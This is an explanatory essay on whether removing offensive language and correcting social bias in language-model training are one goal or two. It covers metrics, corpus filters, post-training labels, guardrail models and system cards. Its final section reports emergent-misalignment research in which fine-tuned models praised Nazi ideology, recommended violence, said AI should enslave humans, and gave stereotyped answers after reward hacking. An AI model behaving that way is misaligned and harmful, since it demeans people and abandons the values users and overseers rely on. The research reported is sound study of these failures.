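# Removing Offensive Language and Correcting Social Bias in Language-Model Training: One Goal or Two?

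## The two goals and where each enters training

A large language model learns to predict the next word of a text by training on a very large collection of writing, most of it from the web. That writing contains slurs, insults and threats, along with subtler patterns, such as doctors who are more often men and nurses who are more often women. A model trained on it reproduces both. In response, developers want to remove offensive language, meaning slurs, insults, threats, profanity and demeaning remarks. They also want to correct social bias, a systematic difference in how a model describes, serves or judges people according to their social group. Methods that reduce the amount of offensive text a model writes are called detoxification, and methods that aim to shrink differences between groups are called debiasing.

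Many developers treat removing offensive language and correcting social bias as a single goal, often under the heading of safety. Whether they are one goal depends partly on definitions and partly on engineering, since some stages of training suit one much better than the other.

### What the terms cover

In this field, toxicity is a score between 0 and 1 that a classifier gives a text for how likely people are to find it rude, hateful or otherwise offensive. A widely used classifier is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) adopted Perspective API's definition, which counts a text as toxic if its rudeness or unreasonableness would probably make someone leave a discussion. They point out that a score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 means the classifier is more certain that the text is toxic, not that the text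 is nastier.

To score a whole model, researchers have it continue many prompts several times each and combine the scores. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) reports the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5. Such figures depend heavily on the number of continuations per prompt. A model with a 2% chance of producing a toxic continuation each time would produce at least one for about 40% of prompts if it continued each prompt 25 times independently.

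Social bias is harder to define than offensive language. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, defines social bias as disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups, and traces these to "historical and structural power asymmetries". Measuring bias requires only finding a difference between groups, but people disagree about whether a given difference comes from injustice, from facts about the world or from a quirk of the corpus.

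Researchers usually separate representational harm from allocational harm. Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed, as when it is stereotyped, demeaned or left out. Allocational harm occurs when a group gets fewer jobs, loans, services or other goods. Studies have dealt far more with representational harm. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 30 gave allocational harm as a reason for the work, but only four offered a way to measure or reduce it.

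The two goals partly overlap in this scheme. Gallegos and colleagues list derogatory language and toxicity among the representational harms, next to stereotyping and erasure, so a slur against an ethnic group is both offensive language and an instance of bias. Profanity aimed at nobody is offensive without being biased, while a model can show bias in polite prose by ranking one group's job applications lower.

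Many researchers also call a single answer biased. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as biased if it states or endorses a stereotype, or merely validates or normalises one, even without a slur. The researchers had a language model generate conversational questions around 240 stereotypes, with explicit hate forbidden in the questions, and all six models they tested gave some biased answers. A language model also judged the answers. Its agreement with the majority label from three of the paper's authors was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is decent but leaves room for disagreement about individual answers. A reader can recognise this kind of bias in a single answer, whereas finding a difference in treatment requires comparing many answers.

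Finally, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. A perplexity of 25 is equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of 1 in 25 at every step. Researchers compute perplexity with a separate model over detoxified output, where a high value suggests broken prose. They also use the detoxified model to compute it over text by or about a particular group, where a high value means the model handles such text badly.

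### From the corpus to the finished product

Developers collect much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Before training starts, they run the text through pretraining filters, which are rules or classifiers that delete some of it. The crudest filter is a blocklist, which removes any text containing a listed word, whatever the context. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audits two classifiers and two blocklists, one of slurs and one of sexual vocabulary. Developers used the list of sexual vocabulary to filter C4, a widely used web corpus.

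With a classifier, developers can set a toxicity threshold and delete every document that scores above it. Welbl and colleagues did this to C4 before training versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on it. A threshold of 0.2 left 85% of the documents, and a threshold of 0.05 left only 22%. When they sampled 25 continuations of each non-toxic prompt from the model trained on unfiltered C4, 44% of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. That figure fell to 28% with the looser filter and was still 17% with the stricter one.

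*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from Switzerland, describes a toxicity filter with a separate classifier for each of nine languages. The filter deleted the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. Four of the five labels in the classifiers' main training data are kinds of "bias" (by race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, and ability) and the fifth is violence and abuse, but each classifier still scores one document at a time.

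Debiasing a corpus differs from filtering it because often no single document is at fault. An article about a male surgeon is fine, but it may be a problem that there are so many more of them than articles about female surgeons. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) describes counterfactual data augmentation, among other remedies. Developers using this method add text instead of removing it. They copy sentences and swap the group words, so that "she" appears next to "surgeon" as often as "he" does.

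In pretraining, the next stage, the model adjusts its parameters to predict each next token, over some 15 trillion tokens for the larger Apertus model. Because the only objective is prediction, the corpus determines most of the outcome for both goals. Researchers have also experimented with changing the training itself. To detoxify a model, they label text as toxic or non-toxic during training and later request the non-toxic kind, or they continue training on text filtered to remove toxicity. To debias a model, they penalize it for giving the same continuation different probabilities depending on which group the text mentions. Yang and colleagues judge that such methods work well but need extra data and become expensive on big models.

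Post-training then uses examples and ratings to shape how the model answers. The Apertus developers trained the model on about 4.2 million example exchanges, then scored candidate answers and trained it toward the better ones. For about 380,000 uncontroversial prompts, the scores came from an existing reward model, a model that predicts which answers people prefer. For about 73,000 controversial prompts, another language model rated each answer from 1 to 9 against a charter of eleven articles, including "Respectful Communication" and "Preventing Harm".

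An insult can lower this kind of rating directly, but unequal treatment is harder to detect. The judge saw only the charter, one question and one answer, and even a later round of ranking compared answers to the same question. A habit of answering one group more warmly than another would therefore affect the ratings only where it showed in a single answer. To correct social bias at this stage, developers have to add comparisons between groups, for instance with pairs of questions that differ only in the group they mention.

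Developers can still intervene once the model is in use, for example by steering or selecting its words as it produces them. Welbl and colleagues generated up to four continuations and kept the first that scored below 0.01 on a separate toxicity classifier, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. This cut the 44% to 5% without any filtering of the training data. Debiasing methods used at the same point change the model's word probabilities so that they carry less information about gender or race. *Test-Time Detoxification* notes that steering a model toward lower toxicity often makes its text less coherent.

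The other option is a guardrail model, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Google's ShieldGemma covers sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment, according to *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety evaluation. None of the four is a category for unequal treatment. IBM's Granite Guardian has a category for social bias, separate from profanity. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) define social bias as text containing prejudice based on identity or characteristics. Their example is an answer about leadership that calls one invented people resilient and another "nurturing and more suited for supportive roles". *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) also scores the assistant's latest message separately for social bias and profanity.

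Categories like these can catch prejudice that contains no rude word, but only when it appears within a single text. If a model gives one group the supporting role across thousands of individually harmless answers, a guardrail model that checks the answers one by one has nothing to flag. The guardrail may even treat groups differently itself. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) investigates whether models refuse requests about some demographic groups more than others.

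### A rate and a gap

Yang and colleagues propose a joint method for both goals, yet they start by separating them mathematically. Toxicity belongs to each text. If p(toxic | x) is the probability, according to a classifier, that text x is toxic, then a model's toxicity is the average over the N texts it has written:

toxicity = (1/N) × Σ p(toxic | x)

Bias belongs to a pair of distributions. Let P_A(x) be the probability that the model writes text x when the prompt mentions group A, and P_B(x) the probability that it writes the same text when the prompt mentions group B. The distance between them is the total variation:

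bias = ½ × Σ |P_A(x) − P_B(x)|

The sum runs over all possible texts. The result is 0 if the model writes the same things equally often about both groups, and 1 if it never writes the same thing about both.

Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so researchers approximate with prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as "The man was known for" and "The woman was known for". They then compare either the probabilities of the words that follow, which Yang and colleagues call local bias, or a property of the whole continuation, such as negative sentiment, which they call global bias. For a property that a text either has or lacks, total variation is the difference between the rates at which it appears for the two groups. Gallegos and colleagues similarly call a model fair to two groups if a chosen statistic differs between them by no more than a small tolerance. They stress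 that the choice of statistic is subjective.

In one example from Yang and colleagues, a model describes a man as an experienced doctor and a woman as a beautiful nurse, which is biased but contains no offensive word. They concede that the border between bias and offensive language is blurry, since one could regard every biased sentence as a small act of aggression. Bias can also be measured by comparing toxicity across groups, and a model may then be biased because it insults some groups more than others.

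A hypothetical example shows how far the two numbers can diverge. Three models each write 1,000 texts about group A and 1,000 about group B. For Models 1 and 3, the gap is the difference between the groups in how often the texts are offensive, and for Model 2 it is the difference in how often the texts make the person a manager.

| | Texts about A | Texts about B | Offensive rate | Gap | Rate and gap after deleting offensive texts |
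|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 200 offensive | 200 offensive | 20% | 0 | 0% and 0 |
| Model 2 | 400 managers, none offensive | 100 managers, none offensive | 0% | 0.3 | 0% and 0.3 |
| Model 3 | 10 offensive | 90 offensive | 5% | 0.08 | 0% and 0 |

Model 1 is the most offensive of the three but treats the groups equally. Model 2 has the lowest offensive rate but the largest gap. Deleting the offensive texts brings the offensive rate of Models 1 and 3 to zero but doesn't change Model 2, which has no offensive texts. To change Model 2, someone has to alter what it writes, and must first decide what the right shares of managers would be.

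If a refusal replaces each offensive text deleted from Model 3's output, requests about A fail 1% of the time and requests about B fail 9% of the time, so the gap of 0.08 returns as a difference in failure rates. Looking only at the gap is no safer, because Model 3 could reach a gap of zero by writing 90 offensive texts about each group, which would raise its offensive rate to 9%.

*Apertus* reports bias and toxicity scores separately for 20 models. On the toxicity test, where the lowest possible score is zero, 19 of them score below 2. On BBQ, a set of questions designed to draw out stereotyped answers, scores range from 45.7 to 78.4, where higher is better. Part of that spread probably reflects general reading ability, so it is weak evidence about bias, but a toxicity score near zero does not determine the BBQ score.

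All this assumes a filter that makes no mistakes. Suppose a pretraining filter wrongly deletes 2% of the acceptable text about A and 10% of the acceptable text about B, from a corpus with a million acceptable documents about each. That leaves 980,000 documents about A and 900,000 about B. B's share falls only from 50% to 47.9%, but B loses five times as many acceptable documents as A, even though the filter was meant only to remove offensive language. These error rates are made up, but the direction of the difference is realistic. Stranisci and colleagues found that both pretraining filters and guardrail models mark acceptable text about some groups as harmful more often than acceptable text about others.

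Views on the two goals fall roughly into three camps. Some people think the goals belong together, because offensive language and unequal treatment often hurt the same people and a model should be free of both. Others think the goals are distinct and that merging them does harm, because efforts to remove offensive words can leave unequal treatment in place or, through errors, add to it. A third group objects to both goals as developers pursue them, arguing that choosing which words and framings to steer a model away from imposes contested values on every user.

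## How developers have merged the two in practice

Developers' own documents only partly confirm that they merge the two goals, which critics who think merging does harm take for granted. The confirmation is partial because "merging" can mean four different things: developers can discuss offensive language and social bias under one heading, judge both by one number, give both the same label in training data, or rely on one remedy for both. A team can do one of these without doing the others, and the potential harm differs a lot among them.

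### One heading

When developers began publishing long reports on large models, around 2021, they usually covered both subjects in one chapter. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021), which describes DeepMind's model Gopher, has a chapter called "Toxicity and Bias Analysis". The researchers ran separate tests. They scored Gopher's continuations for toxicity with Perspective API, measured how strongly the model linked occupations to men or women, and compared the sentiment of its writing about different groups. They also measured its perplexity on tweets in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans.

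In *PaLM*, a report on a Google model, Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022) went further and put toxicity inside a chapter on representational bias. This partly makes sense, since they measured bias by having the model continue sentences about racial, religious and gender groups and comparing the toxicity of the results. But the chapter also includes a toxicity test on sentences from the web that doesn't compare groups.

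Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) grouped bias and toxicity with false claims in *LLaMA*, under the heading "Bias, Toxicity and Misinformation", but they too measured them separately. The average toxicity score of continuations was 0.128 for their largest model and 0.106 for their smallest. For bias, they used pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of them stereotyped, and counted how often the model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped one. The largest model did so for 66.6% of pairs, where 50% would mean no preference.

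In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, sorted 21 risks into six areas. One area, "Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity", covers stereotypes and unfair discrimination, norms that exclude people, toxic language, and worse performance for some languages and groups. They grouped these risks because all of them share an origin: a model that faithfully reproduces its training text also reproduces what is unjust or abusive in it.

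The two problems share an origin, but they may still need different fixes. Toxic language in a corpus is a reason to remove text, while poor performance on a dialect is usually a reason to add text in that dialect. The taxonomy by Gallegos and colleagues counts toxicity among representational harms, but it doesn't settle whether the same fix would work for both problems, because it classifies harms by their effects on people and developers have to address the causes.

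Researchers working on detoxification have used similar headings. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) reviews earlier work on toxicity in a section called "Bias in NLP" (natural language processing), yet it contrasts studies of toxicity there with the larger number of studies on stereotypes. Readers need to take a little care with such headings. The headings may also have encouraged some teams to expect a single fix for both problems, but none of these documents shows that happening.

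### One number

Measuring the two together is more serious, because it can hide a failure in one of them. Solaiman and Dennison (2021) came close to doing this in OpenAI's PALMS project, described in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society*. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on just 80 short texts that showed how a model should answer questions on sensitive subjects such as injustice and human characteristics. The texts reflected values that included opposition to unfair treatment, and one of the two quantitative measures of success was the toxicity of the model's answers.

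In PALMS, Solaiman and Dennison evaluated fine-tuned models using toxicity scores and human ratings of how well each answer matched the intended values. They wanted both measures because toxicity scores have biases of their own. They also looked at which words the models used most often alongside terms for gender, race and religion. The fine-tuned models did better on both quantitative measures, and the improvement was greater in larger models. PALMS partly merged the two goals by using toxicity as some of the evidence about values that go well beyond offensive language.

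Developers have since moved away from merging the two. In its 2023 safety tests of Llama 2, Meta used one benchmark for toxicity and another for differences in sentiment between groups. Two recent system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's safety tests, also treat them separately: OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a less clear case.

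| System card | Measures of hateful or harmful content | Measures of bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Share of answers that break no rule on hate or harassment; forecast rate of harassment in real use | Difference in harmful stereotyping between users with typically male and female names |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Includes a hate category in tests that combine text and images | None of the first ten main headings is for bias |
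| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Share of harmless answers to harmful requests, over 16 policy areas | Political even-handedness; BBQ; election integrity |

OpenAI's hate test for GPT-5.6 uses difficult conversations based on real use. The flagship version answered acceptably in 98.2% of them, compared with 80.8% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI merged two of the test's categories, "hate" and "harassment", because they overlapped. Both concern offensive language, so this merger does not involve bias.

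In the bias test, a user gives a name such as Brian or Ashley and then asks for something like a fairy tale. Another model, GPT-4o, rates whether the answers differ in harmfully stereotyped ways. A model that always made Brian a knight and Ashley a princess awaiting rescue would break no rule on hate, so only the bias test could detect the problem.

That second test covers only gender, and only as signalled by a first name. OpenAI chose its roughly 600 prompts because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, showed a lot of bias on them, and it divides the result by ten to estimate bias in ordinary use. That ratio may not hold for a newer model that behaves differently.

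OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra has main headings for health, hallucinations, alignment and monitorability, among other subjects, but not for bias. This doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI merged bias with another subject. But readers who take a good result on hate as reassurance about bias would be merging the two themselves.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 covers offensive language and social bias in one chapter, "Safeguards and harmlessness," but tests them separately. Another Anthropic system card divides them the same way. Without a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), Fable 5.1 answered 94.67% of harmful requests harmlessly, down from 96.34% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. Most of that drop came from questions about illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. The overall rate is therefore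 a poor measure of offensive language. If the card merges offensive language with anything in a single number, it is with drug advice and other dangers rather than with social bias.

Developers have also widened the word "bias" to cover political lean. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls political even-handedness "the lens through which we train and evaluate for bias". The company wants Claude to treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, OpenAI ran its own test of political bias on GPT-5 with 500 prompts and conceded that the industry has no agreed definition of the term. Meta also used "bias" mainly to mean political lean when it announced Llama 4 in 2025. It reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% with Llama 3.3 to under 2%.

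Political bias is also unequal treatment, but of opinions rather than social groups. A model could argue equally well for and against affirmative action and still rank job applications by the race that each applicant's name suggests. Anthropic still tests for social stereotypes by using BBQ. If a developer tested only for political lean, its bias section would contain no evidence about social bias.

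### One training label

In post-training, developers merge the two tasks in the data, where readers of a system card cannot see it. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowd workers try to provoke a model into harmful answers. At each turn the model gave two answers, and the worker picked the more harmful one. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined for the workers to interpret. They then used these choices to train a preference model, which gives any answer a single score.

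That score combines everything the workers disliked. Suppose one answer contains a mild insult and the other a polite stereotype. The worker's choice records which answer seemed worse but not why, so nobody can later separate it into one signal for offensive language and one for bias. The weight given to the stereotype depends on how many workers noticed it. Insults are probably easier to notice, in which case the preference model would learn more about them, but the choices alone can't confirm that.

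Anthropic's next method made the merger explicit. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgments of harm with a model's, guided by 16 written principles. The model first criticised and rewrote its own answers. Under one principle, it looked for anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", and another principle mentioned "socially biased" content. In a later stage, a model compared two answers under one of the principles and chose the less harmful one.

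A written criticism can be specific about the fault, but a choice between two answers records only a single preference, whether the problem is racism, profanity or bomb-making instructions. Anthropic's researchers combined these harms for practical reasons. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without collecting tens of thousands of human labels for harm, and they described their principles as fairly ad hoc choices made for research. Anthropic has since replaced these principles with a much longer constitution.

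It is easier to argue that using a single label for offensive language and social bias has drawbacks than to demonstrate them. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) was somewhat less toxic than GPT-3 but no less biased, as one would expect if raters' preferences carried more information about offensive language than about bias. But its raters mostly judged helpfulness, so other explanations also fit the result.

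The guardrail model MD-Judge sorts text into six broad domains, one of which, "Representation & Toxicity", covers both offensive language and social bias. Stranisci and colleagues ran it on 257,210 web sentences that had passed all four of the pretraining filters in their audit. Of the sentences it flagged as unsafe, 2,948 (75.1%) fell into this domain. A company might want to block slurs but rewrite stereotypes, and it could not tell from the domain alone which of them a sentence contained.

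A company can recover some of the lost detail by keeping the finer labels in the scheme behind MD-Judge, which has 66 categories below the six domains. Granite Guardian avoids the loss by using separate categories for social bias and profanity.

### One remedy

Of the ways developers have merged the two goals, removing offensive text and expecting that to correct bias has the clearest practical drawback. Pretraining filters are the main example. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) searched 55 technical reports on English-language models for words such as "toxic", "bias", "hate" and "stereotype". They found eight kinds of strategy for keeping harmful text out of training data. Some developers chose trusted sources such as Wikipedia, while others used blocklists of words or websites, or toxicity classifiers.

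Stranisci and Hardmeier found no strategy aimed at the underrepresentation of groups that are vulnerable to discrimination. They count underrepresentation as a harm alongside hostile portrayal, so by their definition developers were addressing only one of the two harms. The open corpus Dolma and the multilingual model BLOOM were partial exceptions. Dolma's developers checked how their toxicity classifier handled different English dialects. BLOOM's organisers held hackathons where language researchers chose websites to include, so the data was selected by people and not only by a classifier.

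Developers seldom describe their filters in enough detail to show what they expect them to achieve. Stranisci and Hardmeier quote Google's report on its Gemma models, which says the aim is to reduce "the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances" but doesn't specify the heuristics and classifiers used. In their 2026 system cards, OpenAI mentions safety classifiers that reduce "harmful or sensitive content", with sexual material involving minors as its example, and Anthropic mentions "deduplication and classification". Neither description shows whether the company still filters out ordinary offensive language, let alone whether it relies on this to reduce bias.

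Relying on filters for both goals is risky because filtering can advance one while setting back the other. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues cited earlier evidence that lowering a model's toxicity can amplify social bias, and they extended it to more models, groups and datasets. Yang and colleagues found that debiased models remained toxic and that detoxification made social bias worse. If both findings hold generally, a developer who applies one remedy and measures only its intended effect will see an improvement but miss the remaining toxicity or the worsened bias.

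*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains that Meta left out websites known to hold a lot of personal information but did no further filtering of the pretraining data. One reason was to avoid "accidental demographic erasure", the loss of text about some groups when developers filter a corpus too aggressively, as happened with the blocklist used for C4. The team also wanted the model to be useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, which requires training on some, and argued that a model trained on such text needs fewer examples to learn safe behaviour in post-training.

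Llama 2's training corpus was not very offensive. A classifier gave about 0.2% of the English documents sampled a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. Even so, on a benchmark built around minority groups, the largest model wrote toxic text in 24.6% of cases before post-training and 0.01% after. The team suspected that light filtering was why Llama 2, before post-training, did no better than other models on toxicity. Meta released both the chat version, which had the post-training, and the version without it.

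Meta did not train a second Llama 2 on heavily filtered text for comparison, so nobody can tell from the Llama 2 figures how much erasure it prevented by not filtering heavily. The decision does show that, as early as 2023, one large developer thought removing offensive text could conflict with representing groups fairly.

A single method can still reduce both bias and toxicity if its designers aim for both. Yang and colleagues' method adjusts a model as it generates text, with one objective for bias and another for toxicity. They report improvements on both with little loss in text quality. Their bias tests covered only gender and race, and the models they used were far smaller than today's.

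## The case for treating them as one problem

Yang and colleagues offer a method for reducing toxicity and bias together, and they argue that developers should not treat the two separately. Their experiments provide one of four main arguments for this view. The others come from the philosophy of hate speech, research on the internal workings of models, and a public failure of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. All four are most convincing for language that is openly hostile to a group.

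### Demeaning speech as unequal treatment

Several legal scholars and philosophers argue that demeaning speech about a group, such as a slur, is itself a form of unequal treatment, whether or not it also upsets its target or leads someone else to discriminate. Mari Matsuda argued in *Public Response to Racist Speech* (1989) that racist speech is one way a society keeps a group in a lower position. She wanted the law to restrict only messages that assert racial inferiority, target a historically oppressed group, and are persecutory, hateful and degrading.

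Rae Langton's *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993), a paper on pornography, starts from the idea that people perform actions by speaking, as a judge does in passing sentence. Langton argued that speech can subordinate a group by ranking its members as inferior, making discrimination against them legitimate or taking away their rights. When a legislator in apartheid South Africa enacted a rule that Black people may not vote, the words themselves created the inequality.

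A stranger shouting on a bus seems to lack that legislator's authority, but Mary Kate McGowan argues in *Just Words* (2019) that ordinary speakers can do something similar. Conversations have norms, and each remark changes what is acceptable next, so a racist remark that nobody challenges can make more racism acceptable in that setting.

Waldron's 2009 lectures *Dignity and Defamation*, which he later expanded into the book *The Harm in Hate Speech*, focus on what a society's public spaces look like. He thinks everyone should be able to go about their business assured that they won't face abuse, discrimination or violence because of their race or religion. In his account, this assurance is a public good, and hate speech damages it by conveying that some people don't count as equal citizens. His examples include a leaflet linking Black Americans to rape and robbery, posters depicting Black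 Britons as apes, and hotel signs reading "Christians only".

The hotel sign especially supports treating the two goals as one. It both announces unequal treatment and demeans Jews, without using a rude word. By the same reasoning, a model that describes an ethnic group as criminal fails at both goals in one sentence.

Waldron's argument covers only part of each goal. He distinguishes attacks on people's standing from offence. He would protect Muslims from the published claim that they are all terrorists, but he would not protect their beliefs from insult. He concedes that the distinction is delicate, since an attack on someone's standing usually hurts their feelings too. His argument doesn't cover most profanity or most insults between individuals, which developers also try to remove. He is also mainly concerned with published words that last, while a chatbot's answer often has a single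 reader.

Waldron also does not try to show that hate speech laws reduce discrimination. *Hate Speech, Dignity and Self-Respect* objects that people's standing as citizens has many sources besides speech. A polite model that ranked one group's job applications lower could damage that group's standing more than a rude model that ranked them fairly. Removing demeaning speech would therefore achieve some equality directly, but the philosophical argument gives developers no reason to expect it to reduce other forms of inequality.

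### A shared source and a joint method

A model learns both faults from the same web text, so it is natural to look for a method that corrects them together. Yang and colleagues built theirs on mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The mutual information between a text x and an attribute a, such as gender, is zero if the text reveals nothing about the attribute. For a single token, they write it as:

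I(x; a) = Σ p(x) × p(a | x) × log [ p(a | x) / p(a) ]

The sum runs over all tokens and all values of the attribute. Here p(x) is the probability the model assigns to the token, p(a | x) is a classifier's estimate of the attribute given that token, and p(a) is a prior the researchers choose.

By changing the prior, they can use one formula for both goals. They prove that, for an attribute with two values, minimising the formula is equivalent to minimising:

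α × KL[ p(x | a = 0) ‖ p(x) ] + (1 − α) × KL[ p(x | a = 1) ‖ p(x) ]

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and α is the prior for the first value. The best solution is a mixture of the two distributions, weighted by their priors. For gender, the researchers set both priors to one half. If "nurse" has a probability of 2% in text about women and 0.4% in text about men, the target for both is the average, 1.2%. For toxicity, they set the prior for "toxic" close to zero, so the target is almost exactly the distribution of non-toxic text.

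The method applies this while the model is writing:

1. It estimates how strongly each candidate token leans towards one gender, by comparing the token's numerical representation with those of a list of gendered words. An existing classifier estimates toxicity.
2. It adds the losses for gender and toxicity together. An extra term spares tokens whose gender or toxicity comes mostly from the preceding text, which helps keep the prose coherent.
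3. It adjusts a small set of the model's parameters to lower the total. It does this for toxicity at every token, but for gender only when the gap between the groups passes a threshold.
4. If the finished text has too high a perplexity, it starts again and adjusts fewer layers of the model.

To test the joint method, Yang and colleagues took 175 prompts containing gendered words from a collection of sentence beginnings found on the web. They paired each prompt with a copy that swapped the gendered word. They then measured how often the model wrote toxic text and how much its output differed between the two genders, including differences in regard, a score for how respectfully a text portrays someone.

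| Method | Aim | Toxicity probability | Regard gap (%) | Toxicity gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unchanged | None | 71.4% | 0.81 | 20.6 |
| DExperts | Detoxify | 19.7% | 0.87 | 20.0 |
| DAPT | Detoxify | 52.6% | 0.77 | 25.1 |
| PPLM | Detoxify | 70.9% | 0.73 | 27.4 |
| Yang and colleagues, toxicity only | Detoxify | 28.3% | 1.14 | 24.6 |
| Trigger | Debias | 40.9% | 0.25 | 24.6 |
| Yang and colleagues, gender only | Debias | 40.0% | 0.56 | 30.9 |
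| Yang and colleagues, joint | Both | 10.0% | 0.24 | 15.4 |

The joint method did best on all three measures. Adding the gender term to the toxicity term also lowered toxicity, from 28.3% to 10.0%. On 10,000 other prompts not selected for gender, toxicity fell from 18.9% to 6.5%. This is probably the best experimental evidence for working on the two goals together.

The table gives less support to the claim that detoxification makes bias worse. DExperts raised the regard gap only from 0.81 to 0.87, which could easily be noise with 175 pairs of prompts. DAPT and PPLM lowered it slightly. The clearest increase, to 1.14, came from the researchers' own method when used only against toxicity. Trigger, which targets only bias, almost matched the joint method on regard, though it was optimised for that score. A better argument for joint treatment is that most single-purpose methods widened the gender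 gap in toxicity.

The method can pursue both goals in a single optimisation, but only after developers define success separately for each. Gender and toxicity have different classifiers, different rules for when to intervene and, most importantly, different priors. Using the gender prior for toxicity would steer the model towards an even mix of toxic and non-toxic text, while using the toxicity prior for gender would make it almost never write about one gender.

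### Shared machinery inside the model

If one mechanism inside a model produced both insults and prejudice, developers could reduce both by changing that mechanism. The main evidence for such a mechanism comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow task badly makes it behave badly in many unrelated ways.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The examples contained no comments on people or politics. The fine-tuned model still gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers praised Nazi ideology, and others recommended violence or said that AI should enslave humans. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* mentions "rampant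 sexism" among the behaviours of such models.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, each of which may correspond to a recognisable idea. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad code or advice, then strengthened each one to see how the model's answers changed.

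OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls the feature with the greatest effect the "toxic persona", a name that refers to a kind of character rather than a classifier's score. Strengthening the feature made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Three of the texts that activate it most are labelled "Nazi war criminal", "Fiction villain" and "Misogynist". With the feature strengthened, GPT-4o said it would go back in time to enslave and kill more Native Americans, and it designed a religion in which women and children were possessions.

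Wang and colleagues think the model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, some of them hateful. In their view, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, which also strengthens that character's other traits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. When they searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

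It is less clear how far this extends to social bias. Wang and colleagues used another model to grade answers and told it to count only explicit racism or sexism as bigotry. Remarks about differences between men and women did not count unless they degraded a gender or implied that people should keep to gender roles. A model could therefore become more likely to assume that a nurse is a woman without its score changing. The grader also put bigotry on the same scale as recommending crimes and wanting power, so readers can't tell from the overall score how much each contributed.

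One example in the paper comes close to a polite stereotype. Wang and colleagues rewarded a version of the model o3-mini for writing insecure code, then asked it about gender roles. Its reasoning mentioned a "bad boy persona", and its answer, which contained no slurs, was that women support and entice while men lead and protect. The model had previously given an answer about equality and personal choice. But a single example can't show how often stereotypes increase along with more obvious hostility.

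Researchers also disagree about whether there is one shared mechanism. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models fine-tuned on different bad data end up with the same internal direction for misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found no general direction that transfers between such models, and they argue that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona. In their experiments, a model's answers were more evil the more closely the question resembled its training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from that data and evilness. Betley and colleagues still consider the cause an open question.

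*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a small experiment posted on an online forum, bears most directly on offensive language. It fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,000 factual answers that another model had rewritten with swear words. Two models screened the answers to exclude hostility and ethnic insults. The resulting chatbot was crude and sometimes selfish but mostly harmless, although one of its answers demeaned a woman in sexual terms.

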